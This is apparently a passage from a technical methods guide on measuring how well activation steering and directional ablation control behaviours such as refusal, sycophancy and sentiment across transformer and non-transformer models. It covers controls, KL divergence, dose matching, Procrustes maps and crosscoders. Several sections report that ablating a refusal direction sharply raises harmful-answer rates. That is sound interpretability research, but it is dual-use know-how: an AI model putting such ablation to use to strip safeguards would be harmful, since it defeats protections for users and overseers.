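*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that activations can grow exponentially with depth under pre-norm. Peri-norm also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which keeps the growth more regular. The stream receives the normalized output, so the write site in a peri-norm arm is after the second normalization.

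Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths varied much more in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama and Qwen models, and attributed this mainly to where Gemma places its normalization. Their explanation is plausible, but Gemma also differs from the others in training data and other parts of its design. Comparing two models that both use RMSNorm and differ only in its placement would test the explanation directly.

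Post-norm is the more informative placement for testing whether linear directions depend on the additive stream. Rescaling alone would not change a direction, because it shortens every part of the stream equally. The gains can change it, because they act on the whole stream and can scale its coordinates by different amounts. Suppose ten successive gains multiply one coordinate by 1.1 and another by 0.9. A vector that starts as (1, 1) then ends as about (2.59, 0.35), having turned by 37°. In a pre-norm model, the gains act only on the layers' inputs, so they leave the vector in the stream unchanged.

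Ablating one fixed direction at every depth could therefore fail in a post-norm arm even if every layer represents the concept linearly. The experimenter can instead extract a direction at each depth in both arms and ablate it there. Training another post-norm arm with all gains fixed at 1 would show whether the gains cause the failure. *Peri-LN* (2025) finds that gradients in post-norm models can vanish during training, so these models may also need their own learning-rate search.

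## Measuring ablation efficacy and steering-induced KL divergence

Once every arm has its direction, the experimenter can measure how strongly that direction controls behaviour. Raw changes in behaviour are hard to compare between architectures because the arms may start from different rates, the same intervention may disturb one model more than another, and a model that can no longer write sensible text also stops refusing.

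### Ablation efficacy

Let b₀ be the rate of the behaviour without any intervention, b_r the rate after ablating the tested direction, and b_c the average rate after ablating control directions. Ablation efficacy is the relative drop from the tested direction minus the relative drop from the controls:

E = (b₀ − b_r)/b₀ − (b₀ − b_c)/b₀ = (b_c − b_r)/b₀.

In the earlier invented example, ablation lowered refusal from 96% to 10% in the baseline and from 81% to 10% in a state-space model, which are relative drops of 90% and 88%. If ablating control directions instead lowers refusal to 94% and 75%, the efficacies are 0.88 and 0.80. The state-space model's efficacy is lower because ablating any comparable direction would have caused part of its drop.

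If a model can succeed by guessing, the rates should be measured relative to chance. When ablation lowers accuracy on a two-way sentiment task from 90% to 60%, the score above chance falls from 40 points to 10, a relative drop of 75%. The formula is also unstable when the starting rate is low. If a model refuses only 5% of the prompts, a two-point fluctuation changes the efficacy by 0.4.

At the other extreme, when ablation has removed nearly all of the behaviour in both arms, efficacy can't separate them, but the log-odds of refusing still can. When Arditi and colleagues ablated their selected refusal directions, the average log-odds on harmful validation prompts ended below zero in all 13 models, but ranged from −4.2 in Qwen 72B to −14.4 in Gemma 2B. Log-odds have no natural zero point for a relative drop, so the experimenter should report the absolute change, again minus the change from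 the controls.

### Controls with matched variance

The usual control is a random direction, which is too weak for ablation. Suppose activations have 768 coordinates and a mean squared length of 10,000. A random direction accounts for 1/768 of that on average, or about 13. If the refusal direction accounts for 400, ablating it removes about 30 times as much. Any larger effect might then reflect only the amount of activation removed. Every direction that passes Jiang's check, which requires at least three times the energy of a random direction, will have this problem.

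A better control has the same variance as the tested direction r but is perpendicular to it. The experimenter can construct one as follows:

1. Compute the variance of the activations along r, using the test prompts.
2. Draw a random unit vector u from the directions in which the activations vary most, such as the first 20 principal components, and a random unit vector w from the whole space.
3. Remove the component along r from both, make w perpendicular to u, and rescale both to length 1.
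4. Form c = cos θ · u + sin θ · w, and adjust θ until the variance along c equals the variance along r.

If the variance is 400 along r, 1,000 along u and 13 along w, and u and w are uncorrelated, the control matches r's variance when cos²θ = (400 − 13)/(1,000 − 13) ≈ 0.39. Twenty such controls per seed would show how much their effects vary. If no direction perpendicular to r has as much variance as r, the experimenter has to use the one with the closest variance and report the gap.

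Another common control shuffles the labels by randomly swapping the two prompts within each pair, then recomputes the difference in means. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that the result retains much of the original direction. For a direction in Qwen3-14B that makes the model less likely to agree with a user's false claim, the cosine between the shuffled and original directions had a standard deviation of 0.58 over 320 shuffles, compared with 0.014 for random directions. Adding pairs does not necessarily reduce this spread, which depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference. If one arm's direction is more consistent across pairs, its shuffled control will therefore resemble that direction more.

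Overlap between shuffled vectors and the original direction r is a bigger problem for ablation than for steering. Shuffled vectors point towards r about as often as away from it, so their steering effects partly cancel when averaged. Ablation effects don't cancel this way, because ablating a vector is the same as ablating its negative. Ablating a vector whose cosine with r is ρ removes a share ρ² of the component along r, which would average about a third for Luo and colleagues' shuffles. Shuffled controls are therefore unsuitable for ablation unless the experimenter first makes them perpendicular to r.

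### Ablating to zero or to the average

Matching the variance is not enough if the activations have a large average component along r. Suppose the component averages 30 on ordinary questions and 34 on bird questions. The concept accounts for only 4 of this, but directional ablation moves activations by 30 or more on average, to a value the model may never have encountered.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation may leave activations in a meaningless place, and reports that it made Paulo and colleagues' RWKV-v5 chat model write nonsense. An experimenter who counted refusals by looking for stock phrases might have recorded a complete success, while one who looked at text quality might have concluded that recurrent models do not tolerate ablation. Either conclusion could be wrong if an offset caused the nonsense.

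Both problems go away if the experimenter sets the component to its average over prompts without the concept, μ, instead of to zero:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ).

In the example, this moves bird questions by about 4 and ordinary questions hardly at all. The controls need to be ablated the same way. Reporting results for ablation both to zero and to the average makes sense, since most published results use zero. If the arms differ under ablation to zero but not under ablation to the average, the difference probably comes from their offsets.

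### Telling damage from control

Even with good controls, an ablation can remove a behaviour by damaging the model. In an experiment on separating classes of text, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) ablated a direction at a single layer. This eliminated the other classes as well as the target class, and perplexity became very high. Judged only by the behaviour score for the target class, the ablation would have looked excellent.

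Experiments should therefore report each efficacy score with the change in loss on unrelated text. Arditi and colleagues measured this change for 13 models, each on text it had generated in response to harmless instructions. Ablating the refusal direction raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068 nats per token. Subtracting the refusal vector at one layer suppressed refusal about equally well but raised the loss by 0.10 to 0.60 nats per token. They suggest that subtraction pushes the activations on harmless prompts, which already contain little of the direction, far outside their normal range.

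The choice of text affects the result. Gemma 7B had a loss of 5.98 on web text even before ablation because the chat model handled text without its template badly, so a further increase would be hard to interpret. For matched arms, held-out pretraining text and harmless prompts in the chat format would cover both uses of the model. All arms should be evaluated on the same text, because text that each model generates would differ between arms.

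The experimenter should fix a limit in advance, for example an increase in loss of 0.05 nats, and count an effect as control only if the increase stays within it. The text for this check has to be separate from any text used to choose the intervention, because a setting that meets the limit during selection may not meet it on new text. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected steering strengths for seven behaviours in four models so that accuracy on three benchmarks would fall by no more than a set amount, then tested the frozen settings on new questions. The average gain in behaviour was 0.125 in selection and 0.124 in the test. But of the 24 settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point, only 9 passed the test for both behaviour and benchmark accuracy. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Sampling noise may explain some of the failures under the one-point limit, because each benchmark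 had only 1,200 to 1,500 test questions.

Protecting a few benchmarks also did not prevent losses on other measures. With the three-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points, though most of the drops for individual models were within the noise because each model answered only 64 questions.

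### Measuring disturbance with KL divergence

Loss measures how much worse the model predicts one particular text. KL divergence measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved, whether or not the prediction got worse. With p for the unsteered distribution and q for the steered one,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical.

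Published KL values are often not comparable because they are measured over different tokens. Arditi and colleagues measured KL only at the last token of harmless prompts, and rejected any direction whose ablation gave 0.1 nats or more. *Ablate and Rescue* averaged over all tokens in its texts. Luo and colleagues averaged over a window of 16 tokens on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A disturbance at the last prompt token may grow or fade over the next 16 tokens, so a value of 0.1 can mean something different in each case.

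The experimenter can compute KL(unsteered‖steered) at every steered position, then average within each passage and across passages, using the same fixed passages for every arm. Reporting the 95th percentile would also show whether a few tokens account for most of the average. The main KL should come from neutral text, because KL on prompts that evoke the behaviour combines the intended change with side effects.

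### KL depends on how confident the model was

The same shift in a model's preferences can produce very different KL divergences, for example when steering lowers the log-odds of the first token in a two-token choice by 2.23.

| Starting probability | Steered probability | KL(unsteered‖steered) | KL(steered‖unsteered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.058 | 0.11 |

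The shift in log-odds is identical, but KL is about nine times as large for the less confident prediction. The last column shows why the direction of the divergence has to be fixed too, since reversing it nearly doubles the second value. For a small shift δ in log-odds, KL is approximately

½ p(1 − p)δ²,

where p is the starting probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 at 0.80 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so for small shifts the ratio would be 16.

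Architectures are likely to differ in confidence. An arm that has learned more from the same data will usually be more confident, and comparing arms at equal loss removes only part of the difference. For example, removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium overconfident, which could lower its KL under steering even if the steering were equally strong. A fixed KL cutoff such as 0.1 nats would then allow stronger interventions in the more confident arm.

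To check for this, the experimenter can report the average entropy (uncertainty) of each arm's unsteered predictions on the same text. If the entropies differ, it helps to group tokens by the probability of the unsteered model's top choice and compare KL within each group.

KL also does not show which way the behaviour moved. Luo and colleagues scaled every vector to give a KL between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts. Adding their direction raised the behaviour score by 4.23, and adding its opposite lowered it by 3.90. The control vectors' effects varied widely within the same KL range. KL therefore measures how much steering disturbs the model's output distribution, and is useful for comparing control only when reported with the change in behaviour.

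### Checking the behaviour score

A behaviour score can mislead even when KL is measured well. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering against random vectors of the same length, using four answer encodings. The average standardized effect was between 4.7 and 5.5 for three encodings and zero for the fourth, which reversed the original encoding. Steering that seems to change a model's opinion may partly be changing its preference for a particular answer label.

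Luo and colleagues found a related problem by writing each question in two versions, one where the user asserts something false and one where the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods, and steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like disagreeing with the user in general than correcting false claims. For a sentiment direction, the equivalent check is to steer both positive and negative reviews and score several word pairs, such as "good" and "bad" or "superb" and "awful".

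Multiple-choice scores may not carry over to free text either. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a language model graded written answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy lowered the average grade from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the average to 2.77. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the grade from 1.86 to about 2.08. The experiment therefore needs at least a sample of free text from every arm, even if the main score uses token probabilities.

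### Setting the steering strength

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same dose in two arms. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently tune the strength ad hoc, which is a particular problem when the models differ. There are four main rules:

| Rule | What is equal in every arm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | Length of the added vector | Ignores the scale of the activations |
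| Fraction of activation length | Added length divided by the average activation length | Includes offsets that are the same for every prompt |
| Natural variation | Added length in standard deviations along r, or in gaps between the class averages | Gives tiny doses where the concept hardly varies |
| Equal KL | Average KL on neutral text | Depends on the model's confidence |

These rules can give different doses for the same vector. Suppose activations in both arms have an average length of 100, and the experimenter adds a vector of length 8 along r. The dose is 8% of the average activation length in both arms. But if the standard deviation along r is 2 in the baseline and 8 in the new arm, the dose is four standard deviations in the baseline and one in the new arm.

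Using the unscaled difference in means makes the comparison depend on the length of that difference. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured the smallest multiple of a refusal vector needed to flip a response from Tülu-3-8B, for several such vectors. On one benchmark, the median multiple ranged from 0.82 to 2.46. The absolute step needed varied much less. Most of the range came from the vectors' lengths, which ran from 2.8 to 5.9, so longer vectors seemed more efficient because the same multiple was a bigger step.

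Dividing by activation length corrects for scale, including the effects of normalization described earlier, but with hyper-connections the read weights still alter the dose. Steering at the same fraction of activation length can still have effects of different sizes. *How Far Can You Steer?* added vectors at 20% of the activation length at seven depths and measured how much the other behaviours changed when one was steered. The average change was 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

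The case for matching KL rests on how models respond to small interventions. Luo and colleagues write the KL from adding c copies of a unit vector v as approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.01 for one vector and 0.09 for another. With c = 2, the first gives 0.02 nats and the second 0.18, although both have the same length. To match them at 0.02, the experimenter would have to make the second vector a third as long.

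Luo and colleagues chose c for each vector by searching on neutral prompts alone, so the search could not favour vectors with a large effect on behaviour. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) instead picks, for each token, the largest listed strength that keeps KL below a threshold. This is sensible for controlling a model, but the strength then changes from token to token, which makes it harder to compare arms.

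None of the four rules is right for every purpose, but experimenters don't need to choose one in advance. If they set the doses as fractions of activation length and record KL, the standard deviation along r, and the class gap, they can convert the results to any of the other units without another run.

### Comparing two arms over a range of doses

A single dose can fall on the steep part of one arm's dose-response curve and the flat part of another's, so experimenters should measure the whole curve, including negative doses. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarizes such a curve by the slope of its best-fit line, which can hide the curve's shape. Suppose that at doses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one model's responses are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and another's are 0, 20, 40, 40 and 40. Both slopes are 10, but the second model reaches the full effect at half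 the dose.

The change in behaviour divided by the KL divergence on neutral text measures how much control the direction gives relative to the disturbance it causes. The invented results below are for a sentiment direction in a baseline and a state-space model, with behaviour scored as the log-odds of "good" over "bad".

| Added length, % of activation | Baseline: change in log-odds | Baseline: KL | State-space: change in log-odds | State-space: KL |
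|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.6 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.160 | 1.2 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 0.700 | 2.2 | 0.160 |

Steering has the same effect in both models when they are compared at equal KL. Each changes by 1.2 at 0.04 nats, or 30 per nat, and by 2.2 at 0.16 nats, though the state-space model needs a vector twice as long to reach the same KL. Comparing the models at equal dose is therefore misleading. At a dose of 10%, steering looks half as strong in the state-space model, with a change of 0.6 instead of 1.2. Dividing by KL at this dose makes steering look twice as efficient there, because it gives 60 per nat for the state-space model and 30 for the baseline.

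For small interventions, the change in behaviour grows in proportion to the dose while KL grows with the square of the dose, so halving the dose doubles the change per nat. Comparing this ratio at equal doses is therefore misleading. Experimenters should compare it only at equal KL, preferably at several values. If the state-space model had changed by only 0.7 at 0.04 nats, its direction would have given less control for the same disturbance. This interpretation assumes that the two models are about equally confident on the neutral text.

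Control vectors need their own curves at the same KL values. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the tested direction's effect. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so the average would have been zero if reversing a vector only reversed its effect. Disturbing the model in almost any direction must therefore have raised this score. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, by contrast, random vectors had an average effect close to zero, so the size of this effect depends on the model and the score.

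Subtracting the random vectors' average effect, 1.12, may overcorrect. If steering in any direction added 1.12 to an effect that reverses with the sign, the effect of +v would be 2.24 larger in magnitude than the effect of −v. The measured difference was 0.33. It is safer to report the control curve alongside the main one, together with half the difference between the effects of +v and −v, which cancels any shift they share.

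Luo and colleagues also found that steering doesn't need an exact direction. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the tested direction had 73% of its effect at equal KL, and those near 0.69 had 91%. These groups mix different kinds of control vector and come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. If the pattern is general, a badly estimated direction weakens ablation more than steering, since ablating a vector with a cosine of 0.69 to the true direction removes only 48% of the component along it. An arm with noisy estimates could then show normal steering but weak ablation.

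### When steering is unreliable

Steering often fails for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-in-means steering in Llama-2-7b-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the desired answer less likely for roughly a third of the samples, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

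An average can hide such failures. Suppose steering raises the log-odds by 1 on every prompt in one arm, and in another raises them by 2 on two thirds of the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the rest. The average is 1 in both arms. Every average should therefore come with the share of prompts on which steering moves the log-odds the wrong way.

Braun and colleagues found two geometric measurements that predict how well steering works. One is the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference, which is high when the pairs agree. The other is the discriminability index d′, which measures how well the two classes separate along the steering direction:

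d′ = (m₊ − m₋)/√((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along the direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. With bell-shaped distributions, a cutoff halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2% of prompts at d′ = 4 and 31% at d′ = 1.

The failures probably do not come from having too few examples, because vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of correlations in one model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) has since used d′ in work on reducing the search over steering settings.

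Poor separation can easily be mistaken for an effect of the new architecture. Suppose a sentiment direction has d′ = 4 in the baseline transformer and d′ = 1 in the recurrent model, and steering works well only in the baseline. The recurrent model may be less trained, the candidate layers may not include the one where sentiment separates best, or the prompts may depend on details the model doesn't retain. Any of these would weaken steering even if steering along a well-separated direction works the same way in both architectures.

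The experimenter can guard against this by measuring d′ and the agreement between pairs before steering. If d′ is similar in both arms but steering is weaker in one, the difference is more likely to be in how well the direction controls the model. If d′ is lower in one arm, the experimenter should repeat the comparison at equal loss, at the other candidate layers, and with concepts that both arms separate well. A gap in d′ that remains after these checks may be a real effect of the architecture, but on how the model represents the concept rather than on whether directions can steer it.

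These measurements have to use prompts that were not used to define the direction. With n prompts per class and activations that vary equally in all of d dimensions, even random labels give d′ ≈ √(2d/n) on the training prompts. For 768 dimensions and 128 prompts per class, that is about 3.5, which would look like excellent separation. On new prompts, random labels give a d′ close to zero. The bias on training prompts is larger in an arm whose activations spread over more dimensions, so it could create a false difference between architectures.

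Even within one model, quite different directions can steer the same behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used three methods to produce refusal vectors at the same layer in each of two transformers. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the parts of the network that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%. In three models, freezing all the attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 9%. Refusal steering in these transformers therefore depends little on changing which tokens attend to which, which is a reason to think it could also work with other token mixers. But if vectors this different can have the same effect within one model, equal effects in two models are weak evidence that the vectors match.

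## Comparing directions between models with crosscoders and rotations

To test whether two arms' directions correspond, an experimenter has to carry a direction from one model's activation space into the other's, using either a fitted map or a crosscoder. Equal ablation and steering effects do not show that the arms use the same direction.

### Why the raw cosine means nothing

Rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to match changes the model's directions but not its computation. In two dimensions, for example, a 90° rotation turns a refusal direction of (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. Other rotations can produce any cosine from −1 to 1.

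Separately trained models differ by an unknown change of coordinates, on top of any real differences. Bosco and Srinivasan report a cosine of 0.01 between refusal directions from different architectures before any mapping, which is about what two random vectors would give.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write out what happens under any invertible change of coordinates M. A steering vector δ becomes Mδ, and a vector v that reads a quantity from the activations becomes M⁻ᵀv. Both vectors change, but their dot product does not:

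(M⁻ᵀv)·(Mδ) = v·δ.

The effect of a steering vector on a readout in the same model is therefore a property of that model, unlike the coordinates of either vector alone.

Dynamic Tanh and Canon layers act on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates would change what these layers compute. Reordering the coordinates would not, so two seeds can still order them differently, and raw cosines between seeds are meaningless in these arms too.

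### Rotations and free linear maps

To fit a map, the experimenter runs both models on the same text, subtracts each model's average activation, and stacks the paired activations as the columns of X_A and X_B. The best rotation is the solution of the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

R = argmin ‖RX_A − X_B‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X_B X_Aᵀ. It can include reflections, but it keeps all lengths and angles. A free linear map can also stretch and squash the space. Experimenters usually fit it by ridge regression, which uses a penalty λ to discourage large entries:

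W = X_B X_Aᵀ(X_A X_Aᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

With 768 coordinates, the free map has 589,824 adjustable numbers and the rotation has 294,528.

Rotations have done surprisingly well in published comparisons. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation aligned the later layers of separately initialized image networks as accurately as a general linear map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) mapped between language models each trained on a different language. A representation's nearest neighbour in the other model was the correct match 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time with a rotation. An unconstrained map with an added offset had a lower squared error than the rotation (0.439 against 0.689) but found fewer correct matches.

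The results for steering are similar. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a rotation transferred steering vectors between models better than the other methods at every layer tested. The transferred vectors scored on average 5.6 points lower on a faithfulness score than the target model's own vectors. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the vector at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, where steering with the rotated vectors was 92% as effective as with vectors from the best free linear map.

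None of these studies compared models that differ in only one component, so some architectural changes may stretch the space in ways a rotation cannot reproduce. Fitting both a rotation and a free map would reveal this. If the free map transfers a direction well and the rotation does not, the two arms may contain the same information in differently shaped spaces.

Procrustes alignment has a version for models of unequal width, although *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* lists equal width among the method's requirements. Murphy and Brostow, like Bosco and Srinivasan, use a rectangular matrix that rotates part of the larger space and discards the rest. Going from Olmo 3 (width 4,096) to Olmo Hybrid (3,840) would discard at least 256 dimensions. The experimenter can check how much of a direction is lost by comparing its length before and after mapping.

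### Steering vectors and probes need different maps

A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from A to B. A probe is a rule for computing a score. To apply A's probe w to B's activations, one first has to convert those activations into A's coordinates with the reverse map, M_BA. Apart from a constant, the score is

w·(M_BA h_B) = (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B,

so the transported probe is M_BAᵀ w.

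For example, suppose B's first coordinate is always twice A's and their second coordinates are equal. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The cosine between the results is 0.8, although the original vectors were identical. A rotation changes steering vectors and probes in the same way, because its inverse is its transpose.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both kinds of transport between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for truthfulness and sentiment. The transported probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Since chance is 0.50, a probe that kept 85% would score 0.84 where the target's own scored 0.90. In 11 of 12 cases, transported difference-in-means vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect than the probes kept of their performance, even though every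 vector disturbed neutral text by the same KL divergence. This is only a trend, because nine of the cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. Still, it is a good reason to test a transported direction's causal effect as well as how well it detects the concept.

### How a map can manufacture agreement

A high cosine after mapping can come from the fitting procedure alone. The clearest case is a free map fitted on fewer prompts than the activations have coordinates. Such a map can send every activation in A exactly to its partner in B. The difference-in-means is a combination of those activations, so if the experimenter computed it from the same prompts,

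W r_A = r_B

exactly, and the cosine is 1. This would happen even if the experimenter paired the wrong prompts, as long as harmful prompts stayed with harmful ones and harmless with harmless, because the class averages would be unchanged.

Using more prompts does not completely remove the problem, because a free map can stretch the space along the direction of interest. For example, a random vector in 100 dimensions might have a length of 10 and a component of 1 along the axis that maps to B's refusal direction, giving a cosine of 0.1. If the map stretches that axis by a factor of five and leaves the others unchanged, the cosine rises to 5/√(25 + 99) ≈ 0.45. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, random directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after the free map was applied.

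For any two unit vectors, some rotation carries one to the other. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore go too far when they claim that a rotation cannot synthesize a direction because it cannot stretch anything. If half the fitting prompts are harmful and half are harmless, the contrast between them may be the largest variation that the two models share. The Procrustes solution would then line up the two refusal directions because of the choice of prompts, whether or not the rest of the spaces matched.

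The best remedy is to fit the map on text unrelated to the concept, as Sadeghi and Becker did. The map then contains no information about the labels, and the directions agree only if the concept has the same relation to everything else in both models.

Model stitching is even more flexible. It feeds one network's activations through a trained map into the later layers of another, and the map is often trained to make the final output correct. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image networks could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another. They suggest that the map learned to produce whatever representation gave the right answer, rather than the one the receiving layer normally gets. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) likewise warns that a successful stitch does not show that two models perform a task in the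 same way. Maps for comparing arms should therefore be fitted to activations, never to the behaviour under study.

### The rotation test between Llama and Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan believe they were the first to transport a refusal direction from a transformer to a pure state-space model. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same harmful and harmless prompts, rescaled each coordinate to equal variance, and fitted a rotation. A probe for harm trained on Llama then separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba with an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself.

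Perfect scores can't reveal differences between the probes, so the researchers also held out one category of prompts at a time and fitted the probes and the rotation on the other seven. In the hardest category, discrimination, the transported probe scored 0.75 and the native probe 0.78. Across the eight categories, the two probes' scores correlated at 0.99. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the transported probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, below chance.

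They also transferred the refusal direction and ablated it. This raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 41.5% after ablating its own direction and 9.0% after ablating a random one. The result was less specific in the recurrent model RWKV-6, where the rate rose from 3.0% to 54.7% but ablating a random direction also raised it to 32.3%.

The mismatched fit shows that the pairing of prompts matters, but the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. A transported probe that nearly coincides with the native one ranks the prompts in nearly the same order, so it has to fail on the same categories. This holds even if the map merely found the target's own refusal axis, although Bosco and Srinivasan argue that such a map would contain no information about which categories are hard. The ablation has the same limitation, since the transported direction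 had a cosine of 0.998 with the native one and ablating either is almost the same intervention.

The rotation may have aligned the directions so closely because the fitting prompts contained exactly the contrast under study. Rescaling the coordinates was also crucial. With raw activations, the cosine was 0.68 from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral, and ablating the transported direction had little effect. Rescaling before the rotation and undoing it afterwards stretches individual coordinates, so the complete map is less rigid than a rotation.

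Fitting the rotation on neutral text would make the test much stronger, as would shuffling the pairs only within each class, harmful or harmless. If the transported probe still scored near 1.00 after this shuffle, the labels alone would have been enough to fit the map.

### What a crosscoder learns

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to several sets of activations. Each model has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds their outputs to get a single list of feature activations:

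f = g(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b),

where g sets most of the entries to zero. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the same formula with a sum over any number of models. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

x̂_A = Σ f_i a_i and x̂_B = Σ f_i b_i,

leaving out constant offsets. Feature i therefore has a decoder vector a_i in model A and another, b_i, in model B. In the original version, training minimizes

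‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i(‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖).

The last term penalizes using many features at once. A newer version, BatchTopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch, so an average of k features are active per token.

If a feature matters in only one model, its decoder vector in the other should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

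ρ_i = ‖a_i‖/(‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖).

A ρ near 1 means the feature belongs to A, a ρ near 0 means it belongs to B, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. If the feature's decoder vectors have length 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, ρ is 0.9. As with a crosscoder over streams, the experimenter has to rescale both sets of activations to similar lengths first, especially if the arms differ in normalization.

### The bias towards shared features

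A crosscoder tends to classify features as shared even when they are not. Suppose a feature common to models A and B would reduce the reconstruction error by 3 in each, for a total of 6. A feature that exists only in A would have to reduce A's error by more than 6 to take its place in the dictionary.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary in advance into A-only, B-only, and shared features. Each model's activations can pass only through its own features and the shared ones. A feature exclusive to one model has a decoder vector of exactly zero in the other and gets no training signal from it.

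They first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concept vectors to imitate a change of architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in an exclusive section. In every design they tried, exclusive concepts took longer to learn than shared ones, which supports the explanation of the bias.

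They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and about 200 features were active per token. For the first pair, the DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained about 82% of the variance. Even the 500 features that the standard crosscoder tied most closely to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

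Among the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken found one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing copyright requests in GPT-OSS. These differences probably come from training data and post-training, though they make no claim about the cause. All four models are transformers, so "cross-architecture" here means across different transformer designs.

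In an architecture comparison, the number of exclusive features in a DFC cannot measure how different two arms are, because the DFC reserves 5% of the dictionary for each model even if the models differ only by a rotation. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature did not.

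### Translating a direction through a crosscoder

A crosscoder can carry over a direction that it did not learn as a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with three persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, extracted from Llama without using the crosscoder. The translation works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between the vector v and every shared feature's decoder vector in Llama.
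2. Keep the ten features with the highest cosines.
3. Average their decoder vectors in Qwen, weighted by those cosines.
4. Rescale the result to the length of v.

The highest cosine with any single feature was 0.38 for the sycophancy vector, 0.35 for "evil" and 0.26 for hallucination, so none of the three vectors was equivalent to a single feature. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made it sycophantic in much the same way as the original vector did in Llama.

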